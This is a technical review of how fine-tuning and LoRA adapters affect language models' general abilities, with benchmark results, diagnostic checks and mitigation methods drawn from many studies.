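In *LogicPro*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) used BBH to compare sets of training data. They turned 2,360 programming problems from the website LeetCode into 540,000 written puzzles. For each puzzle, they ran a program that solved it, recorded the intermediate values, and had a language model use these to write a worked solution. Their account of the training describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning and mentions no adapters.

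Qwen2-7B scored 50.9 percent on BBH after training on LogicPro, a dataset of puzzles made from LeetCode problems, and between 40.8 and 46.2 percent after training on each of seven other logic datasets. Jiang and colleagues also trained it on the original LeetCode problems, where it scored 41.0 percent, and on puzzles whose solutions did not use the intermediate values, where it scored 48.2 percent. The content and form of the training data can therefore change the BBH average by about 10 points.

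These differences are only partly side effects, since LogicPro was meant to improve logical reasoning, which BBH tests. The main results also leave out the models' scores before training, so the 40.8 percent after training on ProofWriter, a set of formal logic exercises, could be a small gain or a serious loss.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made a much narrower change in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They continued the instruction tuning of Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models, for 1,000 steps to reduce sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Their description of the procedure mentions no adapter. The new training prompts paired a claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, with an invented professor's opinion, and the correct answer depended only on the claim. They mixed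 in one part of the original instruction data for every five parts of the new data.

The training reduced sycophancy in all four models on questions of opinion. But the smallest, Flan-PaLM-8B, unexpectedly began to agree with every false statement in a test about addition. The new data contained no mathematics. All its prompts asked the model to choose between "Agree" and "Disagree", so the model may have learned to favour one answer.

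If an adapter made a model always give the same answer, the model would score about 50 percent on a balanced BBH subtask with two possible answers, however well it did before. A researcher who sees scores on several two-option subtasks move towards 50 percent together should therefore count how often the model gives each answer before concluding that its reasoning has become worse.

### What BBH can miss

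The best models score too high on BBH to show much of a gain. Their scores may not reveal losses either, because a model that finds the questions easy could become noticeably weaker and still answer most of them correctly. Losses can also go undetected in weak models. Llama-2-7B was already guessing on the web of lies subtask, so no adapter could have made its reasoning there visibly worse.

A separate problem is that the BBH questions have been public since 2022, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's pretraining data may have included them. If a model has memorized some of the answers, fine-tuning may lower its score by erasing them without affecting its reasoning. A gain can also be misleading if the adapter's training data contains BBH questions or close copies. Newly written questions of the same types would avoid both errors, and a short program can generate them for subtasks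 such as Boolean expressions.

Differences in prompting and scoring also make it unsafe to take the missing baseline from another paper. Akyürek and colleagues put ten solved examples in the prompt, Tian and colleagues used three, and Zha and colleagues used none. Solved examples alone can change a BBH average by more than most of the gaps between these adapters. Scoring also differed, as Jiang and colleagues had another language model grade the answers.

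### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the successor that Kazemi and colleagues built, removes the ceiling for now. It replaces each BBH task with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. Its overall score is an adjusted harmonic mean of the task accuracies:

n / (1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(aₙ + 1))

where n is the number of tasks and each a is an accuracy in percent. A harmonic mean rewards models with no weak spots. A model that scores 60 percent on each of two tasks gets 61, while one that scores 90 and 30 gets only 46, although the ordinary average is 60 in both cases. The added 1 is needed because a single accuracy of zero would otherwise make the formula unusable.

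This suits a ranking of general reasoning ability but makes the overall score a poor detector of side effects, since it depends so much on the weakest tasks. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on 22 tasks and 4 percent on another, for an overall score of 31.2. If the weakest task falls from 4 percent to 0, the overall score drops to 15.0. If one of the other tasks falls from 40 percent to 20, a far larger loss, the overall score only drops to 30.3. A researcher looking for side effects should therefore compare the individual task scores.

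Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, used the new suite to look for side effects and also tested the starting model. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry, physics, or translation between English and eight other languages. The training data contained questions and answers but no reasoning. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 64, using a learning rate 20 times as high for LoRA.

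Their general score gives equal weight to BIG-Bench Extra Hard, competition mathematics from AIME, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows this score next to the target task score, both before and after training.

| Training data | Method | Target score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | LoRA | 19.3 → 28.6 | 42.2 → 42.7 |
| Chemistry | Full fine-tuning | 19.3 → 59.7 | 42.2 → 33.6 |
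| Physics | LoRA | 90.2 → 92.8 | 42.2 → 38.0 |
| Physics | Full fine-tuning | 90.2 → 90.7 | 42.2 → 16.3 |
| Translation | LoRA | 29.5 → 20.5 | 42.2 → 41.4 |
| Translation | Full fine-tuning | 29.5 → 35.9 | 42.2 → 6.9 |

LoRA preserved far more of the general score than full fine-tuning in all three fields. The physics result is the strongest evidence for LoRA, because LoRA also did better on the target task. In chemistry, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning, so part of its advantage may come from having changed the model less. In translation, LoRA made the model worse at the target task, so its small general loss matters little. Fully training selected layers and freezing the rest also limited the damage. After translation training, this method kept the general score at 39.1 and raised the target score to 35.7.

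The physics adapter still lowered the model's general score by 4.2 points. Tu and colleagues don't report the three parts separately, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A 12.6-point drop on one part or a 4.2-point drop on each would give the same figure. The harmonic mean makes it even harder to tell a broad decline from a small change on a few weak tasks. The experiments used one training seed by default, which matters more for this drop than for the collapses under full fine-tuning.

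Tu and colleagues also tried other LoRA settings on the translation data. Ranks 16, 32 and 64 left the general score at about 41.4, and rank 128 lowered it to 38.9. Rank-stabilized LoRA, a variant that divides α by the square root of the rank instead of by the rank, lowered the general score to 0.7 and the translation score to 0.5. If α stayed at 128, this variant raised the factor that multiplies the adapter's output from 2 to 16.

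## Whether a lower score means a lost ability

When an adapter causes a real drop on BBH, the model may no longer be able to solve the problems, or it may still be able to but answer in the wrong format, stop too early, or skip the intermediate steps it needs. The score alone doesn't show which has happened.

A user who keeps sending the same prompts gets worse answers whether or not the model has lost the ability. But if the ability survives, a clearer prompt or a better program for reading the answers may recover most of the loss, and a developer can prevent it by changing the form of the training answers. If the ability is gone, the developer has to limit how much training changes the model, or teach the skill again. For example, adding logic puzzles to the training data would achieve little if the model has only stopped writing the final line that the scoring program looks for.

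### Short answers and missing answer lines

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models of about 4 billion weights on 9,600 short questions and answers about either engineering or biomedical research. The table shows the effect of full fine-tuning, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Test | Change in score (points) | Median answer length (words) |
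|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| BBH | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | no written answer |

The first four tests require a written answer. On MMLU, the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. On BBH, the share of answers the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6 to 45 percent. That increase is about as large as the drop in score, though some of the unreadable answers would have been wrong anyway.

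The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general instructions had averaged about 340, so this looks like the carry-over of answer length that Krishna and colleagues described. When asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital. But length doesn't explain the whole drop in scores. On IFEval, the pass rate fell by 11 points for rules about length and by at least 55 points for rules about structure or required content.

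LoRA lowered scores on the five tests by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 28.1 for full fine-tuning on the same data, but it also learned only about a third as much. The contrast with MMLU is suggestive but not conclusive, because MMLU differs from the other tests in both content and scoring. Scoring the same questions both ways would separate the effect of scoring from that of content.

### Reasoning-trace collapse

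Reasoning models write their working in a marked block before the answer. Most fine-tuning data has no such block, so training on it can teach a model to stop reasoning in writing. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied this with LoRA adapters of rank 16. They trained four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no reasoning block, and compared five ways of preparing the data:

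- Empty block: the training text contains the markers of a reasoning block with nothing between them. This is the default for Qwen3-8B.
- No block: the training text goes straight to the answer.
- Masked block: the text contains an empty block, but the training ignores it, so the model gets no reward for leaving the block empty.
- Response only: the training ignores both the prompt and the empty block.
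- Distillation: another model, GPT-5-mini, writes reasoning to fill the block, which worked for 90 percent of the examples.

The valid-reasoning rate is the share of responses with a complete, non-empty reasoning block that a program can separate from the answer. Twist and colleagues also calculated accuracy for those responses alone. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B on 256 questions from each benchmark, averaged over two seeds.

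| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid reasoning | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid reasoning | GSM8K accuracy when reasoning is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Empty block | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 | 98.4 |
| No block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Masked block | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 96.7 |
| Response only | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 |
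| Distillation | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 97.1 |

With empty blocks, chemistry accuracy nearly doubled, but valid chemistry reasoning disappeared. Training rewards a model for reproducing the training text, which contained useful explanations but no reasoning block. A developer who looked only at the target score would have picked this adapter as the best of the five and missed its 16-point loss on GSM8K.

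That loss doesn't seem to come from worse reasoning. When the adapted model completed a reasoning block, it was right 98.4 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini also judged its reasoning correct in 92 percent of 100 sampled cases, compared with 94 percent before training. Accuracy among valid responses can mislead if a model reasons only on the easy questions, but this could have had little effect here because the starting model had solved 95 percent of all the questions.

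Most of the drop in the score probably came from responses in which the model started reasoning but never finished. The share of these responses rose from 1.6 to 18.2 percent, which nearly matches the drop. Another 21.7 percent of responses had an empty reasoning block. If every unfinished response was counted as wrong, about 93 percent of the responses with an empty block must have been right.

Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, shows the opposite case. After training with empty blocks, it produced valid reasoning on every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 85.9 to 70.1 percent. The reasoning itself had probably become less reliable, since missing reasoning can't explain the drop.

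The larger Qwen3-14B also quickly stopped producing valid reasoning on chemistry, and its reasoning blocks were empty or missing, while its chemistry accuracy rose. Masking and distillation kept the valid-reasoning rate high. Twist and colleagues ran this experiment with one seed and report the results as curves, without a table of scores.

### The task-inference hypothesis

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed a more general explanation. A language model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the training data. A model fine-tuned on short medical answers might then treat a logic puzzle as another question that needs a short answer.

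"Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference" tests whether fine-tuning erases an ability or only makes the model less likely to use it. The first test used a small transformer that solved regression problems from examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on one family of problems made it worse at another, but changing the prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data, while still requiring the same skill, restored part of the lost performance. For real language models, the prompts were translated out of English, because most fine-tuning data is in English. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened. Translating a prompt can't teach a model a skill, so the recovered ability must have survived fine-tuning.

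*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) similarly found that models specialize to the format of the training data near the start of fine-tuning, and that this is an important reason they lose the ability to learn from examples. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, also traced many drops in performance to the first steps of training on a new task. They call such a drop spurious forgetting because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task.

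*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the knowledge must have survived. The researchers trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, then partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, although its facts never reappeared. Fine-tuning had first shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, which favoured the new answers. It later reversed much of that shift. When the researchers subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared.

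A slower decline followed as small changes to individual facts built up, and this one did not reverse. A drop in score can therefore reflect both knowledge the model has lost and knowledge it still has but fails to use.

### Six checks on a real drop

Suppose a company trains a LoRA adapter on short answers about product warranties, then tests the adapted model on 250 BBH questions about tracking three shuffled objects. The prompt asks for step-by-step working and a final line with the option letter. The starting model gets 205 right and the adapted model gets 145. The table shows invented results for the first five checks. The second, third and fourth rows each keep the changes from the rows above.

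| Test | Starting model right | Adapted model right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 205 | 145 | 60 |
| More lenient answer extractor | 208 | 170 | 38 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 210 | 198 | 12 |
| Longer answers allowed | 211 | 206 | 5 |
| Option probabilities, no written working | 95 | 94 | 1 |

The first check is to read the answers that flipped. Here the adapter broke 70 correct answers and fixed 10 wrong ones. Of the 70, 25 name the right book without its letter, 30 give a wrong letter with no working, 9 stop in the middle of the working, and 6 work through every swap but make a mistake. Only the last 6 look like failed reasoning. Reading some of the fixed answers is useful too, because a new scoring rule based only on the broken ones would favour the adapted model.

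The second check is to regrade both models' outputs with a program that accepts any clear statement of the answer. If the gap closes, the original program was marking correct answers wrong. In the invented case, regrading removes 22 of the 60 questions in the gap.

The scoring rule can greatly change the result. Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, tested a LoRA adapter on arithmetic questions. Under exact match, both the starting model and the adapted model scored zero. When only the final number had to match, the starting model scored 13.3 percent and the adapted model 64.0 percent. Lenient scoring can also be wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scoring program took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response as the answer, so it marked models wrong for explaining why the other options were false. On one test, this gave their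 adapted model a false advantage of almost 30 points.

It also helps to compare accuracy only among answers that contain the requested final line. On Greek mathematics questions, Kirouane and Petrocheilos's released Qwen adapter scored 83.3 percent, against 92.9 for its starting model. Among answers with the line, the scores were 95.8 and 96.0. On commonsense questions, the same restriction reduced the gap from 6.6 points to 4.0. Format therefore explained nearly all of the mathematics loss but less than half of the commonsense loss.

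For the third check, the tester adds a few solved examples, with full working, to both models' prompts. If the adapted model catches up, it could already do the task but wasn't giving the kind of answer the prompt called for. In the invented case, the gap falls from 38 questions to 12 because the model writes out the swaps again.

If the examples don't help, the model may still have the ability. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, showed mathematically, for a simplified kind of transformer, that fine-tuning all the attention weights can make a model worse at learning from examples. The adapted model might therefore fail this check because it has become worse at using the examples, even though it has kept the skill being tested.

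The fourth check is to raise the limit on answer length, which reduces the gap in the invented example to 5 questions. This helps only if answers were reaching the limit. After chemistry training, Olmo-3-7B, another of Twist and colleagues' models, left 55 percent of its GSM8K reasoning unfinished, but fewer than 1 percent of its responses had reached the limit, so raising it would not have helped. On chemistry questions, nearly all of its unfinished responses had reached the limit.

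Next, the tester can ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities each model gives to the option letters. If the adapted model still ranks the right option first as often as before, it has probably kept the relevant knowledge. On the shuffled objects, both models score close to the 83 expected from guessing, because neither can follow the swaps without writing them down. The tester therefore cannot tell from the 1-question gap whether the adapter harmed the reasoning.

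Kirouane and Petrocheilos had similar results when they asked for only a letter. All 12 of their adapted models had scored lower on commonsense questions, by about 3 points, but the loss disappeared when the same 300 questions were asked in the letter-only format. There was instead a gain of 1.7 points, which could be noise. On logic questions, the letter-only format pushed the starting model below chance, so it could not be used to compare the models there.

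The last check is to detach the adapter and repeat the original test. In the invented case, the score returns to 205, which confirms that the adapter caused the drop. If it had stayed near 145, the cause would have been something else, such as a changed prompt or a software fault. This check can't show whether the adapted model had lost the ability, because detaching always restores the starting model.

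After all six checks, the gap is down to 5 questions. If that comes from 12 losses and 7 gains, the one-sided p-value is 0.18, which is not clear evidence that the model has become worse at following the swaps. The company should rewrite some of its training answers to include working and a final line. Until it does, anyone who uses the original prompt will see a 24-point drop.

A large gap that survives these checks doesn't prove that an ability is gone. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same 579 mathematics solutions about eight times each. The model solved 95.4 percent of the test problems. After 20 more updates on unrelated instructions at a high learning rate, it solved 59.3 percent, even though Sheikh opened the reasoning block for it. Its score fell further than that of a model that had seen many different solutions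 once each. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the first model stopped early recovered only 41 percent of that extra drop.

Sheikh had decided in advance to interpret such a result as lost competence. But five updates of reasoning training on 160 new examples then closed 98 percent of the gap. Twenty updates on chat responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked equally well. Brief retraining on the format alone is therefore a stronger check than a new prompt, because it can restore the use of a skill without teaching it.

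### What CapTrack measures

A tester can only investigate drops that the chosen benchmarks reveal. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items, to look for changes that tests of knowledge would miss. They sort the results into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning, staying faithful to a source, and coping with reworded questions or other languages.
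- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers, and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how it carries out instructions, including output formats, the use of tools, conversations with several turns, and citations.

Each result is a relative deviation, which is the change in score as a percentage of the starting score, like the relative gain in Huan and colleagues' index. Thede and colleagues call a drop of 1 to 5 percent minor, 5 to 10 percent moderate, 10 to 20 percent major, and anything larger catastrophic. A 6-point drop is therefore moderate if the starting score was 80 but catastrophic if it was 20.

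They tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 80 billion weights, after further training on legal or medical data. The table shows some of the average relative changes, in percent, after instruction tuning on the legal data.

| Capability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Covering the relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
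| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3 percent for Llama and 11.3 percent for Gemma, much less than some of the default behaviours. Gemma's willingness to attempt incompletely specified tasks fell by 54.9 percent, and Llama's performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4 percent. Larger models were not consistently more stable. In a matched comparison, preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, caused an average loss of 2.7 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for instruction tuning.

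A short list of standard tests can miss damage from fine-tuning. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7 percent on IFEval, but its multilingual results fell by 16.4 percent.

Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs rather than harm. A law firm, for example, may want shorter answers. The smallest bands can also be noise. The benchmarks average about 690 items each, so at a flip rate of 10 percent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is 2 percent of a score of 60. A low score in the CAN group doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability, since several of the group's tests require written answers that can fail because of their form.

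The main results seem to come from full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, LoRA reduced the losses only by making the model learn less about law.

### Choosing tests that would reveal the damage

Tests that grade content and form separately are especially useful because a test of content alone can miss a decline in form. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used MathIF, which combines a mathematics problem with a rule about the response, such as using only lowercase letters. Fine-tuning raised mathematical correctness from 40.6 to 65.0 percent, but the strict score for following the rules fell from 50.1 to 21.3.

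One instruction-following benchmark is not enough, because different benchmarks measure different things. Zou's instruction adapter for Qwen3-8B raised the FollowBench score from 0 to 4 but lowered the score on IFBench, which has stricter rules that a program can check, from 12.2 to 11.2 percent. The adapter also lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every rule from 25.0 to 14.3 percent. Those percentages would fit 7 and 4 successes out of 28 prompts, so the IFEval drop is weak evidence by itself.

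The tests should also include prompts the adapter was never meant to handle. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained on nutrition. When a query was not about food, the model acknowledged this 99.6 percent of the time before training and 10.7 percent afterwards. Neither a nutrition test nor a general knowledge test would have revealed this change.

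For the warranty adapter, a reasonable set of tests would be BBH with written working, MMLU scored both by written answers and by option probabilities, two instruction-following tests, and a sample of ordinary customer messages in every language the company serves. For each test, the company should record answer length, missing final lines and, for a reasoning model, the valid-reasoning rate. It should choose the tests before training and keep the list short, because every extra comparison makes a real drop harder to confirm.

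## Whether the adapter or the training recipe decides the size of the effect

Some researchers attribute LoRA's small side effects to its low rank. Others think any method would do as little damage if it trained the model as gently. Choosing LoRA is itself a precaution if low rank limits the damage, but if gentle training does, developers have to choose the learning rate and length of training with side effects in mind, whichever method they use.

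### LoRA and full fine-tuning on four customer tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, a company that adapts models for business customers. They used four customer datasets, called security, leasing, support and docs. They first searched for the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. LoRA then achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out examples of the target task.

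O'Neill and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen model with both methods, on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered IFEval scores by similar amounts. Both 8B models scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning itself rather than its length, because scores had already fallen considerably after two epochs. More epochs increased the loss in about half the combinations of model, method and task, but individual cases varied a lot. Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on the support task, scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, so nearly all of its loss came from the extra epochs.

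Performance also fell on every task the model had not been trained on. After eight epochs, scores on the other customers' tasks were 0.05 to 0.44 below the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on the trained task rose by 0.32 to 0.66 on three datasets and hardly at all on leasing, where the starting models already did well. These figures average over both methods, so they don't show whether LoRA did less damage. Eight epochs is about four times as long as the researchers recommend.

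The gains on the trained tasks warrant some caution because the same automated judge helped produce the training data and scored the fine-tuned models. A model drafted each training answer and revised it until the judge passed it, so a high score partly means that the fine-tuned model has learned what this judge accepts. This objection applies less to the losses, because nobody wrote the leasing data to satisfy the support judge, and IFEval scores answers with a program. But the data comes from a few commercial tasks and belongs to customers, so the experiment is hard for others to repeat.

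In some follow-up tests, O'Neill and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 10,000 or 15,000 examples but used only 50 IFEval prompts, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.07. IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in 10 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.15. If the extra epochs made no difference, 10 or more drops would happen about 2 percent of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because the comparisons share two starting models.

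Both methods used the learning rate with the best validation loss on the target task. The tie on IFEval is therefore good evidence that LoRA doesn't protect instruction following when developers tune for the target task alone. It doesn't show what happens when they also tune to limit side effects.

### Learning rate and schedule

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, studied that kind of tuning, though only with full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs with many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each update). On a tool-use task, a lower rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the target test by 1.03 points, or one of its 97 questions, but preserved 9.27 points on a suite of general tests.

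The table shows their results on two other tasks, in percentage points. "Best balance" is the setting where the target gain plus the change in the general average is highest.

| Target task | How they chose the setting | Target gain | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Best target score | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Chemistry questions | Best balance | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Bar exam questions | Best target score | 23.3 | 9.9 |
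| Bar exam questions | Best balance | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam questions | General loss limited to 2 points | 7.3 | up to 2 |

Gentler training on chemistry removed most of the damage with almost no loss of learning, but on the bar exam, limiting the damage reduced learning by two thirds. With the loss in general ability limited to 3 points, a method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 18.5 points on the bar exam, while ordinary fine-tuning gained only 7.3. The choice of method can therefore matter even after careful tuning.

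*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* suggests why large steps do more harm, based on experiments on four models with about 1 billion weights each. Doubling the size of an update roughly doubles the shift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the fall in training loss. A model trained in large steps therefore shifts further before it reaches a given loss. Most of the difference arises early in training.

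*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but worsened performance on the new task. The paper proposes a schedule called FINCH, which makes the rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss on the current batch. Steps are small when the loss is high and grow as it falls. Joshi and colleagues' smaller batches may explain their better results, since more updates per epoch can make up for smaller steps.

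The usual schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, which may also limit the damage. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on support for eight epochs with and without the decrease. Validation loss was almost the same, but the IFEval score was 0.39 with the decrease and 0.15 with a constant rate. They ran each setup only once.

Tuning for side effects takes more testing, but Joshi and colleagues found ways to reduce it. Three general tests (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as their full suite of nine categories. They also tried a search that starts with small batches and a middling learning rate. If general performance has dropped by more than 2 points, the search moves to a lower rate, and otherwise to a higher one. It tested 4 settings instead of 21, and found the best balance on two tasks but fell 2.7 points short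 on the bar exam.

Their measure of balance averages the nine categories, so an 18-point loss in one counts as only 2 points. They also looked for a way to detect harmful runs without general tests, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones.

### Epochs and the optimizer

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, while the judge's score on the target task held steady or improved up to eight epochs. A developer who chose the number of epochs by the target score could therefore train four times as long as one who stopped at the lowest validation loss, and the model could lose more of its ability to follow instructions.

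For the same training time, training on new examples is usually better than repeating old ones. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with new examples, validation loss fell by an average of 16 percent. They did not measure whether this also reduced side effects at an equal amount of training.

Training for fewer epochs is not enough to prevent forgetting if the learning rate is too high. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training, before stopping sooner could have helped. Longer training is not always harmful. Ren and colleagues found that eight epochs of training on long mathematics solutions reversed early drops in performance on other tasks. The effect of extra epochs seems to depend on the data being repeated.

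The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can also matter. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning gave the best trade-off when it used the same optimizer as pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the standard optimizer, AdamW, and with a newer one called Muon. Target scores were similar, but IFEval scores averaged 0.09 higher with Muon. If Qwen's developers pretrained the model with AdamW, the two findings conflict. O'Neill and colleagues tested only one model per optimizer on each dataset, so their evidence is weaker.

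### Rank, α and the choice of layers

O'Neill and colleagues also varied rank and α on two Qwen3 models, but measured only validation loss. With α at 32, the loss fell as rank increased to about 64, then levelled off. Ranks 32, 64 and 128 gave almost the same loss, so a developer could choose among them based on their side effects without doing much worse on the target task.

It is hard to say which rank is safest because, with α fixed, raising the rank also lowers α/r, so comparing ranks partly means comparing update sizes. There is no simple rule for α either. A larger multiplier reduced forgetting in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments but did severe damage in Tu and colleagues' translation experiment. The safe value of α probably depends on the learning rate, but O'Neill and colleagues did not vary the two together.

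The evidence on layers comes mostly from full fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues and Pandey both limited the damage by freezing part of the network, but neither result shows which layers should go without a LoRA adapter. Xie and Alanwar's formula could help identify them, because it predicts which matrices are most likely to develop intruder dimensions.

### Broader data and replay

Thede and colleagues compared legal data with Tülu 3, a large general collection, and found no consistent advantage for the general data. It slightly increased losses in mathematics and reasoning, but made the model more robust to reworded prompts. Removing the general examples from their legal mixture also had mixed effects. They conclude that finer properties of the data matter more than its breadth. Answer length and format are plausible examples of such properties.

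Replay, which mixes general text into the training data, often preserves general ability, according to *Finetune Once* (2025). But the best proportion varies by subject, and finding it takes a lot of compute. Trying one, two, three, four and five parts general data to one part target data means processing 20 times as much data as the target dataset contains.

The benefit can also be small. In the Brazilian clinical study, replay reduced the average loss on outside tests by only 0.5 points with one dataset and 0.2 with the other. The replayed data was English web text, which may have done little to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions or answer questions in Portuguese.

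### Protecting the weights that matter

Instead of making every update smaller, a developer can restrict the changes most likely to do harm. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, do this with a method called LaLoRA:

1. Attach a new, untrained adapter.
2. Give the model a small batch of questions from each of several tests that represent its earlier abilities.
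3. For each adapter weight, calculate how strongly a small change would affect the probability of the right answers. Square this value and add up the results to get the weight's importance, F.
4. Train on the target task, but add a penalty to the training loss for moving important weights.

The penalty is

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where wᵢ is the current value of a weight, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the overall strength. If one weight has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1, moving the first costs 100 times as much as moving the second by the same distance. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model's answers, so every weight in A has an importance of zero. In practice, the basic version of the penalty holds only B in place.

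Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters. The table shows scores averaged over three seeds. The source score covers WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The "plain penalty" treats every weight as equally important.

| Method | Source score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, strong protection | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, gentle protection | 63.5% | 25.3% |
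| Plain penalty, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Plain penalty, gentle | 63.3% | 24.8% |

With strong protection, LaLoRA kept 4.0 points more than ordinary LoRA on the source tests and lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, which is less than the variation between seeds. The strong plain penalty kept slightly more on the source tests but lost 6.4 points on GSM8K, so knowing which weights matter was valuable. With gentle protection, that knowledge made almost no difference.

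The source tests also supplied the questions used to estimate importance, which could make the method look better than it would on other abilities. Sliwa and colleagues partly addressed this by estimating importance from WinoGrande alone or ARC-Challenge alone, which still reduced forgetting on all three tests. But all three are multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether LaLoRA protects written reasoning or instruction following.

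### Limiting the strongest directions during training

Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, limit how strong each part of the adapter can become. Their method, SCLoRA, writes the adapter as a sum of channels, each with a strength given by its singular value, and trains the channels' directions and strengths separately. After an update, it reduces any strength above a ceiling to that ceiling. The ceiling for each matrix comes from the singular values of the original weights.

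They trained Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions and measured perplexity on books and web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Strongest singular value of the adapter | Target score | Perplexity, books | Perplexity, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 6.61 | 7.61 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 21.46 | 77.6% | 11.36 | 15.26 |
| SCLoRA | 8.70 | 81.0% | 8.29 | 10.71 |

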